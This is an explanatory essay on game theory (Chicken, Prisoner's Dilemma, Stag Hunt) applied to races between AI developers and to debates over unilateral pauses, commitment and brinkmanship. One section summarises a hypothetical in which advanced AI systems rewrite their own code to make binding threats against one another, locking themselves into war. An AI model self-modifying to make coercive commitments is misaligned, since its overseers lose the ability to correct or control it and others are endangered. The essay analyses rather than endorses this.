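# Chicken-Game Dynamics in AI Development Races: When Visible Unilateral Restraint Is Read as a Concession

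## The game of Chicken and three games close to it

Chicken is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It describes a contest in which each side wants the other to give way, and both do worst if neither does. In the usual story, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. In the 1950s, writers on nuclear war used the story to describe the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The model may or may not fit companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems.

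Suppose two such developers must each choose to race, meaning to develop at full speed, or to hold back, meaning to slow or stop development for safety. Each wants to get ahead, but also to avoid a catastrophe that becomes more likely when both race. If one visibly holds back, does that lead the other to hold back too, or encourage it to keep racing? Some people think a developer that holds back alone lets its rival win. Others think it should stop even so. Still others think whether it should hold back depends on what its rivals do. These groups disagree about facts and values, but also, often without saying so, about which game the developers are in.

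### Two comparisons that fix the game

Two developers, each choosing whether to race or hold back, can produce four outcomes. A developer's payoff is the overall value it puts on an outcome. The letters T, R, S and P, taken from research on the Prisoner's Dilemma, stand for the four payoffs. T ("temptation") is the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, and S (the "sucker's payoff") is the payoff for holding back while the rival races. Each developer gets R ("reward") if both hold back and P ("punishment") if both race. A payoff can be an average over several possible results, so P can be very low even if a joint race has only a modest chance of causing an enormous disaster.

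A best reply is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular move by the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves that are best replies to each other, so neither player would gain by changing only its own move, though the outcome may still be bad for both.

A developer's best replies depend on two comparisons. If the rival holds back, the developer compares the payoff from racing (T) with the payoff from holding back (R). If the rival races, it compares the payoff from racing too (P) with the payoff from holding back (S). These comparisons give four possible games under two mild assumptions: each developer prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P), and a developer that holds back would rather its rival did the same (R > S). In the table, R is always 2 and P is always −6, and only T and S change.

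| | S > P: better to hold back if the rival races | P > S: better to race if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **T > R: tempting to race if the rival holds back** | Chicken (T = 3, S = 1) | Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 3, S = −7) |
| **R > T: better to hold back if the rival holds back** | Harmony (T = 1, S = 1) | Stag Hunt (T = 1, S = −7) |

Oye (1985) tells the stories behind the games' names in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on why states sometimes cooperate with no government above them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the authorities hold two prisoners whom they can convict only on a minor charge. A prisoner who informs on a silent partner goes free, while the partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate one. Informing is better whatever the partner does, so both inform, and both do worse than if they had kept quiet. A developer has payoffs of this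 kind if it thinks a rival's victory would be even worse than a dangerous race. With the numbers in the table, racing gains a developer one point whatever its rival does, so both race and end at −6 each when they could have had 2 each. The usual remedy comes from outside the game. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* applies the same ordering of payoffs to national defense, which no one would pay for voluntarily, and gives state-imposed taxes as the solution.

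In the Stag Hunt, a group of hunters surrounds a stag. If all of them stay, they all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and those who stayed eat nothing. No hunter wants to leave while the others stay, but each might leave out of fear that another is about to. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, one in which both players hold back (stay) and one in which both race (leave). The obstacle to reaching the better one is the players' doubt about each other.

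Harmony requires no cooperation. Oye's example is a believer in free trade who thinks open borders are best for a country whatever its trading partners do. (Oye's own test for harmony is whether a player prefers S to T. The test in the table holds the rival's move fixed, as finding a best reply requires.) Oye also describes Deadlock, which the assumption R > P excludes. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so an agreement would produce no shared gain. A developer that considered the dangers negligible and delay costly might well be in this position, and from outside its behavior would look just like that of a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

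### Chicken in numbers

Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in the order of the last two payoffs. In Chicken, T > R > S > P, so a joint race is the worst outcome, worse even than losing. Each pair in the table below gives the first developer's payoff, then its rival's. The figures are invented to illustrate the ordering.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer races** | −6, −6 | 3, 1 |
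| **First developer holds back** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

An outcome is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing its move alone. If both hold back, either could go from 2 to 3 by racing, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. If both race, either could go from −6 to 1 by holding back, so mutual racing is not one either. If the first developer races and the rival holds back, the first would fall from 3 to 2 by changing its move and the rival would fall from 1 to −6, so this outcome is an equilibrium. The same is true with the roles exchanged. Chicken therefore has two pure equilibria, meaning that each player chooses one move with certainty, and exactly one developer races in each.

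The players disagree about which of the two equilibria they want. *Game of Chicken* (2006), an entry in an online dictionary of game theory, notes that both are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The players therefore cannot choose between them by appealing to the common good. Something else has to settle the choice, such as one driver visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

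There is also a third equilibrium, in which each player leaves its move to chance. Suppose that the rival races with probability q. The first developer can then expect 3(1 − q) − 6q, or 3 − 9q, from racing, and 2(1 − q) + q, or 2 − q, from holding back. If one of these is larger, it should simply make that move. It has no reason to prefer either move only when they are equal, which happens when 8q = 1. The general formula is

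q = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)),

which here comes to 1/(1 + 7), or 1/8. T − R is the gain from racing past a rival that holds back, and S − P is the loss from failing to yield to one that does not. When both developers race with probability 1/8, neither can do better by changing its odds, and this is the mixed equilibrium. Each expects 2 − 1/8 = 1.875. Both hold back in 49 cases out of 64 and exactly one races in 14. In the remaining case, with probability 1/64 or about 1.6 percent, both race.

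So each player does slightly worse in the mixed equilibrium than under mutual restraint, which would give 2, and the entire difference comes from the occasional joint race. A shared coin toss would be enough to avoid joint races. If the players agree that the first developer races on heads and the rival on tails, each expects (3 + 1)/2 = 2 before the toss, and neither gains by breaking the agreement afterward. The loser of the toss gets only 1, but would get −6 by racing anyway.

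The worse the collision, the less likely players in the mixed equilibrium are to drive straight on. The dictionary entry gives a crash a payoff of −100 and the other outcomes payoffs of 1, 0 and −1. With these payoffs, the formula gives each player a 1/100 probability of driving straight on, so they crash in one game in 10,000 on average. The order of the payoffs alone determines the two pure equilibria, but the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium also depend on the payoffs' sizes. This qualifies Oye's remark that in a game played once, only the order of the payoffs can affect how likely cooperation is.

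The 1/8 may not be a reliable forecast, though, because each player's odds are those that leave the *other* player indifferent, so they depend on the other player's payoffs. If only the first developer comes to fear a joint race more, and its P falls from −6 to −100, its own probability of racing in the new mixed equilibrium is still 1/8, while its rival's falls to 1/102. Most people would expect the more frightened developer to become more cautious instead. The calculation is better read as showing that two players who understand Chicken perfectly still run some risk of collision when they have no means of coordinating.

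### From hot rods to nuclear strategy

The name "Chicken" is older than the mathematical game. *Chicken* has meant a coward since at least 1600, according to *Games of chicken from hot rodders to politicians*, an article on the phrase. The article also cites an Irwin Shaw story, which it dates to 1940, in which two drivers ram their cars in a "chicken fight". Its earliest example of "game of chicken" comes from a photo essay on teenagers and hot rods in *Life* magazine of 7 November 1949, which described two versions. In one, a driver took his hands off the wheel at 60 or 70 miles an hour, and the first person to grab it or touch the brake was chicken. In the other, two cars approached each other, each with its left front wheel on the white line. The film *Rebel Without a Cause* (1955) made the game famous with another version, in which two cars race towards a cliff. The film's version is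 a poor guide to the payoffs because a driver who jumps out before the cliff does nothing for the other driver, whereas in the head-on version a single swerve saves both.

The word "brinkmanship" entered nuclear diplomacy at about the same time. In January 1956 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told *Life* that getting to the verge of war without getting into it was "the necessary art". A few weeks later the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson reproached him for "boasting of his brinkmanship". In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, the philosopher Russell (1959) wrote that brinkmanship was a policy adapted from a sport of "youthful degenerates", which he described much as *Life* had, including the white line. Statesmen, however, staked the lives of hundreds of millions of other people as well as their own.

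Russell blamed both sides for playing at all. He expected that the game might be played safely a few times, but that sooner or later loss of face would seem more dreadful than annihilation. In payoff terms, S, the payoff for yielding, would fall below P. The players would then be in a Prisoner's Dilemma instead of Chicken, and neither would have a reason to swerve.

O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, disputes the common belief that game theory shaped early nuclear strategy. Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and others discussed Russell's highway metaphor, but the mathematical game of Chicken appeared only in the mid-1960s. O'Neill credits it to two peace activists: Russell for the analogy, which O'Neill dates to 1957, two years before the book, and Anatol Rapoport for defining the two-by-two game in 1965. *2 × 2 games played once*, a paper on laboratory games,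 cites a 1966 study by Rapoport and Albert Chammah for Chicken as a model of "strategic preemption", where the advantage lies in moving first. In 1971 the political scientist Glenn Snyder published an article on Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma as models of international politics, and the two games have been standard alternatives in that field ever since.

The two-car story and the payoff table are both simplifications. Drivers choose over several seconds and governments over days, so *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis as a dynamic game of chicken, one that unfolds over time. Coates, in *Bertrand Russell, nuclear war, common sense*, argues that the two-car picture was already becoming inadequate when Russell's book came out, because more countries were acquiring nuclear weapons. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had to consider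 how the United States would respond if it struck China's nuclear sites. AI development also has more than two competitors and goes on for years, so the two-by-two games are only a first approximation to it, but they are enough to show why people who agree that a race is dangerous can disagree completely about a pause.

### The same pause in four games

Suppose the first developer stops, everyone can see this, and no one expects it to start again. The rival then knows the first developer's move and only has to compare T with R. The table gives the rival's best replies in the four games.

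| Game | Rival's best reply to a developer that races | Rival's best reply to a developer that holds back | What the pause does to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Hold back | Race | Frees it to race |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race | Race | Nothing |
| Stag Hunt | Race | Hold back | Makes it safe to hold back |
| Harmony | Hold back | Hold back | Nothing |

In Chicken, a visible pause is a concession because it makes racing the rival's best reply. A rival that expected the first developer to race would have held back. Instead it races and gets 3, while the developer that paused gets 1. Each would have expected 1.875 in the mixed equilibrium, so the pause leaves the cautious developer worse off and its rival better off. It also removes the equilibrium's 1/64 chance that both race, so an observer who cared only about that risk might still approve of the pause.

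In the Stag Hunt, visible restraint has the opposite effect from the one it has in Chicken. If two developers race only because each expects the other to race, both get −6. When one visibly stops, the other's best reply changes from racing to holding back, and both payoffs rise to 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival races either way, so a developer that pauses only lowers its own payoff from −6 to −7. In Harmony, the rival holds back either way.

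A developer's own fears may explain why it paused, but its rival's response depends on the rival's T and R, and the two developers need not be in the same row of the first table. A company that would never race past a stopped competitor can easily and wrongly assume that its competitor feels the same way. Oye relays a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma are often inappropriate models of international situations. An analyst who sees conflict should first ask whether the parties have any common interest, and one who sees cooperation should ask whether anyone was tempted to cheat. The same caution applies to AI companies, because two companies racing side by side could be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock, a Stag Hunt without trust, or a game of Chicken in which neither has swerved yet.

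## How visible commitment decides a game of Chicken

The payoffs of Chicken do not determine which player will yield, but a player can decide this by giving up the option to yield while the other is watching. Game theorists call this a commitment, meaning a step that removes a player's own later options, or attaches a penalty to them, so that others can predict its move. A rival can be forced to hold back by a commitment to race, and can be freed to race by a commitment to hold back.

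### The driver without a steering wheel

In the standard illustration, two cars are speeding towards each other when one driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The other driver swerves because he knows the first driver no longer can. Writers on strategy usually credit the story to Herman Kahn, an American who wrote several widely read books on nuclear war. An article in the New Statesman cites the trick and feigned drunkenness as cases in which it could be rational to appear irrational. Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality" in *On Escalation* (1965). *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a selection from his books, reprints his definition and a 1962 passage about a negotiator who announces that one side must be reasonable and that it will not be his. Kahn thought a reckless dictator would gain a good deal from this, but that a democracy with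 allies could not use it because its threats had to look prudent.

A drunk driver might still swerve, so his rival has to guess whether he will. A missing steering wheel removes that uncertainty, even if the driver is sober.

The theory behind the story comes mainly from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a plainer version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), a driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other driver, realizing this, has to give way. Schelling argues more generally that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying more would now leave him worse off than walking away, since he would gain less than $4,000 on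 the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

The buyer profits without lying, because he has changed his own incentives for the worse and the seller responds to the new ones. In the running example of Chicken, a developer that binds itself to race leaves its rival a choice between 1 for holding back and −6 for racing. The rival holds back and gets 1, while the committed developer gets 3. Each could expect 1.875 from the mixed equilibrium.

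### What the tactic requires

A driver who merely shouts that he will not swerve has not changed his incentives. Suppose the first developer promises to race and the rival races anyway. The first developer would then do better to break its promise, because holding back would raise its payoff from −6 to 1. The promise therefore binds only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds S − P = 7. This minimum penalty rises as the collision gets worse.

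Throwing away the wheel passes this test because the driver cannot get it back. Most real commitments are penalties, which someone may be able to waive. In the house sale, the seller could offer the holder of the bet a small sum to cancel it, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the holder with nothing. Schelling notes that the buyer could guard against this by betting with many people, since the seller could not easily negotiate with them all. Reputation is a more common safeguard. A union that bargains with many employers cannot quietly concede to one, because the others will hear of it. A government negotiator may be bound by a law that the legislature has no time to change. An AI developer might sign contracts for computing power that are expensive to cancel, but money it has already spent does not commit it in the same way, because that money is gone whether it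 races or stops.

The rival must also see the commitment and understand it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, and plans to announce it a few days later, but the attack comes first. While the machine was secret, it could make an attack more destructive but not less likely. A vague commitment is also weak. Schelling points out that an opponent can undo a commitment by making its terms unclear, so that the audience whose opinion was supposed to enforce it can no longer tell whether the promiser has complied. A developer that promises to "slow down for safety" without saying what it will stop doing leaves itself and others room to dispute whether it has kept its promise.

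The rival does not have to fully believe the commitment. Suppose it thinks the first developer will race with probability c and otherwise hold back. Racing then gives the rival an expected payoff of 3 − 9c and holding back gives it 2 − c, so it should hold back if c is above 1/8. This is the same 1/8 as in the mixed equilibrium, because it is the probability at which the rival is indifferent between racing and holding back. A joint race is so bad here that the rival should hold back even if it thinks the promise to race is probably a bluff.

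The timing of a commitment also matters. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first makes an offer with these words wins, because the other side can only accept it or get nothing. If the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer's own oath at $16,000 only destroys the sale. Likewise, in Chicken, a commitment to race can make a rival yield only if the rival has not already committed to racing.

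Finally, the rival must still be able to yield. Schelling borrows the term "last clear chance" from accident law for the final moment at which someone could have prevented a crash. A successful commitment leaves that chance to the rival. It fails if the rival's brakes have gone as well, or if yielding would be even worse for the rival than the collision (its P is above its S). Schelling likewise says that an enemy under threat needs some tolerable way out, or it may react like a trapped lion. Russell feared that statesmen would come to dread loss of face more than annihilation, in which case this requirement would no longer hold.

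### What happens when the promise is to hold back

A binding promise to hold back has the same effect as a visible pause that no one expects to end. In Chicken, the rival's best reply is to race, which leaves the promiser with a payoff of 1. The table shows the rival's best replies to this promise and to a binding promise to race in all four games. The brackets give the resulting payoffs, with the promiser's first, using the same values of T, R, S and P as before.

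| Game | Reply to a binding promise to race | Reply to a binding promise to hold back | Effect of the promise to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Hold back (3, 1) | Race (1, 3) | Provokes racing |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race (−6, −6) | Race (−7, 3) | Leaves a racing rival racing |
| Stag Hunt | Race (−6, −6) | Hold back (2, 2) | Secures restraint |
| Harmony | Hold back (1, 1) | Hold back (2, 2) | None, since the rival would hold back anyway |

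Chicken is the only one of the four games in which a developer gains by promising to race. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the promise changes nothing, because both developers would have raced anyway. In the Stag Hunt it locks them into the worse equilibrium, and in Harmony it leaves each of them a point worse off. A developer gains by promising to hold back only in the Stag Hunt, and only if both would otherwise have raced out of mistrust. Whether a commitment helps or harms therefore depends on the game, and anyone who recommends a public pledge to stop is relying on a view about which game this is, even if they don't state it.

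In Chicken, a promise to race and a promise to hold back both remove the 1/64 chance of a joint race, provided that the rival makes its best reply. They differ in what happens if it does not. If the rival races despite a promise to race, each developer gets −6, the worst outcome in the game. If the rival responds to a promise to hold back by holding back too, perhaps out of conscience or because its payoffs are not those of Chicken, each developer gets 2. A developer that commits to holding back therefore avoids the worst outcome, but it will probably lose, because the rival's best reply is to race.

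This difference matters because a developer does not know its rival's payoffs. Suppose the first developer has Chicken payoffs and assigns probability p to its rival preferring to yield rather than race to a collision. A binding promise to race then brings 3 with probability p and −6 otherwise, or 9p − 6 on average. A binding promise to hold back brings at least 1, even against a rival that is certain to exploit it. The promise to race is therefore better only if p is above 7/9, which means the developer must be at least 78 percent sure that its rival would rather yield. If the rival would respond to restraint with restraint, the promise to hold back brings 2, and p must be above 8/9.

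Doubt about whether a promise is binding affects the two promises differently. In Chicken, a promise to race makes the rival hold back if the rival gives it more than a 1/8 chance of being real. A promise to hold back makes racing the rival's best reply only if the rival is more than 7/8 sure that the developer will keep it, because any larger doubt makes racing too dangerous. In the Stag Hunt, the rival does better by holding back once it is more than 1/2 sure that the developer will too. (With probability h that the first developer holds back, the rival expects 9h − 7 from holding back and 7h − 6 from racing, and these are equal at h = 1/2.) With these invented numbers, a pledge that the rival believes with a probability between 1/2 and 7/8 would secure restraint in a Stag Hunt without inviting a race in Chicken. The exact range depends on the payoffs, but if a joint race is disastrous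 enough, a pause has to be very convincing before it becomes a concession.

A promise to hold back is also more credible than a promise to race. In Chicken, a developer that has promised to hold back gains from breaking its word only if the rival holds back too, and then it gains only 1 point, the difference between R and T. A developer that has promised to race could gain 7 points by breaking its word. A sincere developer may therefore make a concession by accident, just by being open about its plans, but it is unlikely to commit itself irrevocably to racing without noticing. All these results concern promises that stand whatever the rival does. A promise to hold back only while the rival does too would give the rival a different choice, between R and P.

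### When both drivers throw away the wheel

Both drivers may decide to throw away the wheel. Schelling gives the example of two bargainers who negotiate by letter. An oath binds its writer once signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If each signs before receiving the other's letter, they are bound to incompatible positions and cannot reach a deal.

Suppose, with the same payoffs as in the running example, that each developer must decide whether to bind itself to race without knowing the other's decision. If only one does, the other sees this in time and yields, so the committed developer gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets −6. If neither does, they play the original game, where each expects 1.875 from the mixed equilibrium. Deciding whether to commit is therefore another game of Chicken, with 1.875 instead of 2 as the payoff for mutual restraint.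 By the same formula as before, each developer commits with probability 1.125/8.125, or 9/65, which is about 14 percent.

The probability that both developers race is now 2/65, or about 3.1 percent, roughly double the 1.6 percent without any means of commitment. Simultaneous commitments account for 1.9 percentage points, and the original game, played when neither has committed, accounts for the other 1.2. Each developer's expected payoff falls from 1.875 to about 1.75. So although a means of commitment would benefit a developer that alone had it, both developers are worse off when both have it.

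A player can try to gain an advantage in this second contest as well. Schelling observes that a bargainer known to be out of reach has an edge, because the other side must allow for the fact that no message can deter him from committing himself. Someone who expects a threat can switch off the telephone, appear too stubborn or too ignorant to respond, or act before the threat arrives. Schelling mentions that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. If both sides adopt these defenses, the side that is better at avoiding messages wins the contest, and signals are more likely to be missed. In *Rebel Without a Cause*, as the New Statesman article recalls, one driver goes over the cliff because his sleeve has caught in the car door. He can no longer jump, just as if he had committed himself, but nobody else knows this.

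A failed commitment does not have to end in a crash if there is time to undo it. Once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would usually prefer that no one carry it out. But they disagree about how to cancel it, because each way leads to a different settlement, and Schelling warns that they may be unable to cancel it. It helps to offer the committed side an excuse, such as an interpretation of its promise that a moderate retreat would still satisfy.

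Schelling also argues that players who understand that both might commit themselves at once have a reason not to try. He adds that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, only a variety of methods that are mostly ambiguous or uncertain. Commitments like throwing away the steering wheel may be much less common in practice than in books about strategy. The political scientist Dan Reiter finds that national leaders rarely tie their own hands in disputes and prefer to keep a way out.

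### Commitment races

That reassurance depends on commitment being difficult. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the future of AI, asks what would happen if it were easy. He was concerned with bargaining between advanced AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by rewriting their own code. His argument applies to "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how the present situation came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten others they expect to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they will give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

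The result is a race to commit, and its worst feature is that it rewards committing before thinking. The agents would collectively gain by learning more about the world and one another before binding themselves, but each gains individually by committing early. Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly, though each is based on a respectable theory of fair division. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as an outrage, and their commitments lock them into all-out war. Neither wanted a war, and a little more thought beforehand might have prevented it.

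"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn of one another's commitments, which may differ from the order in which they make them. An agent that can predict a rival's commitment before making its own is in the same position as a driver who has just seen the other driver throw out the steering wheel, even if the rival has not yet committed. This gives agents a strange incentive to avoid learning about each other, because once an agent knows its rival is committed, its best reply is to yield.

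Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent that saw the danger would weigh it against the advantage of going early. It would then commit itself sooner than is good for everyone, when it might not yet be wise in every respect that matters. He answers the objection that people rarely make ruinous threats by pointing out that people cannot rewrite themselves at will and that they live among others who remember how they behaved. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy but, luckily, could not make herself do it.

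The post has no formal model or evidence from real systems, and Kokotajlo labels its claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held. Its argument also assumes that agents give in to every credible commitment. If agents were known never to reward a premature commitment, others would have no reason to make one, but an agent that made one anyway would still cause a collision. A mandatory delay before commitments became binding might also help, because players who had announced incompatible positions could withdraw them, but they might then compete over when to announce during the delay.

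Unlike the agents Kokotajlo had in mind, AI companies have reputations, staff who can object and governments above them, and they cannot rewrite their own motives overnight. But the pressure to decide early could still affect them. If a company expects its rivals to yield to whoever first builds an enormous data center, or first declares that it will never stop, it has a reason to act before it knows how dangerous the technology is.

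### Brinkmanship and shared risk

Throwing away the wheel threatens certain disaster if the other driver fails to respond, and few people would dare to do it. A milder option is to take steps that raise the chance of disaster for both players, without deciding to bring it about, and leave the rival to judge how much of this risk it can bear. Schelling calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and strategists call it brinkmanship. The threat is credible because the final outcome is partly outside the threatening player's control. It is easier to believe that a crisis over a small dispute might get out of hand than that a government would deliberately start a nuclear war over it.

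Suppose the rival is racing, and the first developer races alongside it for a while before giving up. During this time, there is a probability r that events slip out of control and the joint race runs its course, which gives each developer −6. Otherwise the first developer yields, and the rival gets 3. The rival's expected payoff is 3 − 9r if it persists and 1 if it yields at once. It should therefore yield if r is above 2/9, or about 22 percent, just as it would if the joint race were certain to run its course.

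The smaller risk is much easier for the developer making the threat to accept. If the rival will not yield, the developer can expect a payoff of 1 − 7r, which is about −0.6 at r = 2/9, compared with −6 for a fully committed driver. It can therefore threaten a rival that is more likely to defy it. Threatening a certain collision is better than yielding at once only if the chance of defiance is below 22 percent, but for a risk just above 2/9 that limit rises to about 56 percent. Kahn reached a similar view by different reasoning. A passage in Wohlstetter's selection holds that nations may be better deterred by a small risk of utter destruction than by the certainty of lesser damage.

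In practice, neither side knows how much risk the other will tolerate, so the players raise the risk gradually. Kahn described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking" and arranged the steps between a minor crisis and all-out war on a 44-rung ladder. A reviewer of his *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books compared this competition to adolescents playing chicken. At each rung, a player can yield or hold on longer. Suppose one more step carries a probability h of losing control and a probability y that the other side yields, and the player intends to yield after this step if neither happens. Compared with yielding now, the step gains 2y and loses 7h. If h is 1 percent, the step is worth taking whenever the player thinks there is more than a 3.5 percent chance that the other side will yield.

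That threshold is very low, and it is the same at the next step. If both players keep meeting it for 20 steps, they run a combined risk of about 18 percent, even though each was always about to stop and neither chose a risk above 1 percent at any step.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how little of the risk may be under anyone's control. President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba put pressure on the Soviet government by creating a risk that someone would fire. Then an American pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another American aircraft over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and warning systems gave false reports of missiles. Dixit and colleagues' model of the crisis suggests that it came very close to the brink. That result depends on what the modelers assume each side would have accepted, and Kahn remarked that no one knows the probability that things will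 go wrong.

In the two-by-two table, a collision requires both players to choose to race to the end, but in brinkmanship it can happen even when both fully intend to yield in time. The advantage goes to whichever side can tolerate more risk or is less aware of it, and neither has to throw away its steering wheel. In a race between AI developers, the steps might be a shortened safety test, an earlier release, or a larger training run begun before anyone understands the last one. At each step, a developer could stop and let its rival go ahead, or it could tell itself, perhaps correctly, that one more step adds hardly any danger and that its rival must be nearly ready to slow down.

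## The case that holding back alone hands the race to a rival

Many people who want AI development to slow down would still advise a single developer not to stop first. They expect that its rivals would carry on and the developer would lose its place, leaving the world no safer or even less safe. There are three arguments for this advice. First, a rival that sees one developer stop may gain by pressing on. Second, if the careful developers stop, the least careful will lead. Third, a developer that is ahead could use its lead for safety work when the danger is greatest, so it should not give up that lead early.

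These arguments rest on different assumptions, though writers often treat them as one. Only the argument about the rival's reply could depend on whether the developers are playing Chicken. The other two can be right even if the rival would race no matter what.

### How the rival would reply

In politics, the rival is usually China. In a 2025 interview with The New York Times, US Vice President JD Vance asked whether China would pause too if America did, and suggested that Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if it didn't. The blogger Scott Alexander parodies this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a supporter of a pause proposes an agreement with China that each side could verify. The opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead while America paused alone, and the supporter protests that almost nobody wants America to pause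 alone. The activist group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China also signs, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, writes that no country should stop by itself and fall behind.

The satire targets people who confuse a mutual pause with a one-sided one. It does not dispute that a one-sided pause would fail. The supporter says outright that it would, so both characters agree that China would not stop if America did.

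That belief is about China's T and R, and it is true in both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. But an American pause would cause China to race only in Chicken, since in the Prisoner's Dilemma China would race anyway. Most people who invoke China write as though it will race whatever America does. That is a Prisoner's Dilemma argument, though they seldom name the game. In that argument, "handing the race to China" means letting China win a race it would have run anyway. To argue from Chicken, they would have to claim that China would slow down if America kept racing.

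In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the United States and its allies must therefore reach it before China. He doubts that a treaty would hold, because either side could break out of it quickly. He also fears a close race that leaves neither side any margin for safety. He proposes that the United States and its allies build a commanding lead, then offer China a deal once China can see that it will not win.

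This resembles throwing away the steering wheel, because America's evident determination to race is supposed to make China give way. But only China needs to have Chicken payoffs. Aschenbrenner regards a Chinese victory as so bad that America should race even if China does, which gives America the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the numbers used so far, America races whatever China does, and China's best reply is to hold back, so America gets 3 and China gets 1. If America paused instead, China would race and America would get −7, which is ten points less. If both countries had Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, pausing would lower America's payoff by only one point. The argument about replies is therefore strongest in this mixed game.

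Aschenbrenner's plan could fail if China dreads an American victory as much as he dreads a Chinese one. China's S would then fall below its P too, and both countries would race to −6. He would offer China a share of the technology's peaceful benefits, which in payoff terms is an attempt to raise China's S. The plan works only if the offer is good enough and China believes it.

The supporter in Alexander's dialogue also argues that China is losing the race and so has a stronger incentive to pause than America has. This is a reason to expect China to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P), but not to expect it to stop if America already has. A country that is behind could use the other's pause to catch up, which raises its payoff from racing alone (T). China might therefore welcome a joint pause but exploit a one-sided one, so America can consistently seek a deal with China while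 refusing to stop first.

### "Against SURA"

Alexander argued against stopping alone in "Against SURA", an autumn 2026 essay. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He was arguing with people who, like him, fear that AI might kill everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the essay in his newsletter, thezvi. He quotes its definition of SURA as the view that stopping alone and raising the alarm is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway."

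Alexander lists three demands that follow from this view. They apply to companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) is a serious problem. Such a company must stop even if it expects others to go on. Its employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. A country convinced of the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects a country such as China to keep racing.

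These are demands for an unconditional pause, one that continues whatever rivals do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that the better proposal is a pause that ends if nobody follows. Alexander's case is strongest against an unconditional pause, so the rest of his argument is best judged as an objection to that kind of pause.

He compares SURA with two plans of his own. Plan A is to work for a global pause. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the rules on AI chips that a pause would need. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centers that house them would register with the government and submit to inspections. Data centers that train AI would publish basic facts about their work and be able to prove which code they were running. Eventually, software in the chips would let either America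 or China halt them at any time. Alexander calls the resulting deal "trustless", because neither side could defect even if it wanted to.

If the machinery worked, neither country could race while the other held back. That would remove T and S from the game and leave only a choice between R and P. R is higher than P in Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but not in Deadlock, so Plan A would suit the first three games but not the fourth. Getting both countries to build the machinery is a separate problem. Weinberg (2026), in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, reports on a related proposal from a working group led by two Berkeley academics. The group would stop production of chips that can train new frontier models and replace them with chips that can only run approved ones. The group concludes that a pause of at least a decade is feasible, but it assumes that leaders would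 already prefer to pause if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that they would soon detect any cheating.

Plan C is Alexander's name for what remains if there is no global pause. *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay by Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, breaks it into steps. The companies that take alignment seriously race now to widen their lead over the others as much as possible. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause, though by then there may be only one such company. They then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as they can, and release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up. Buterin rejects the plan as a form of "we are the good guys", but his outline is a fair guide to how it would have to work.

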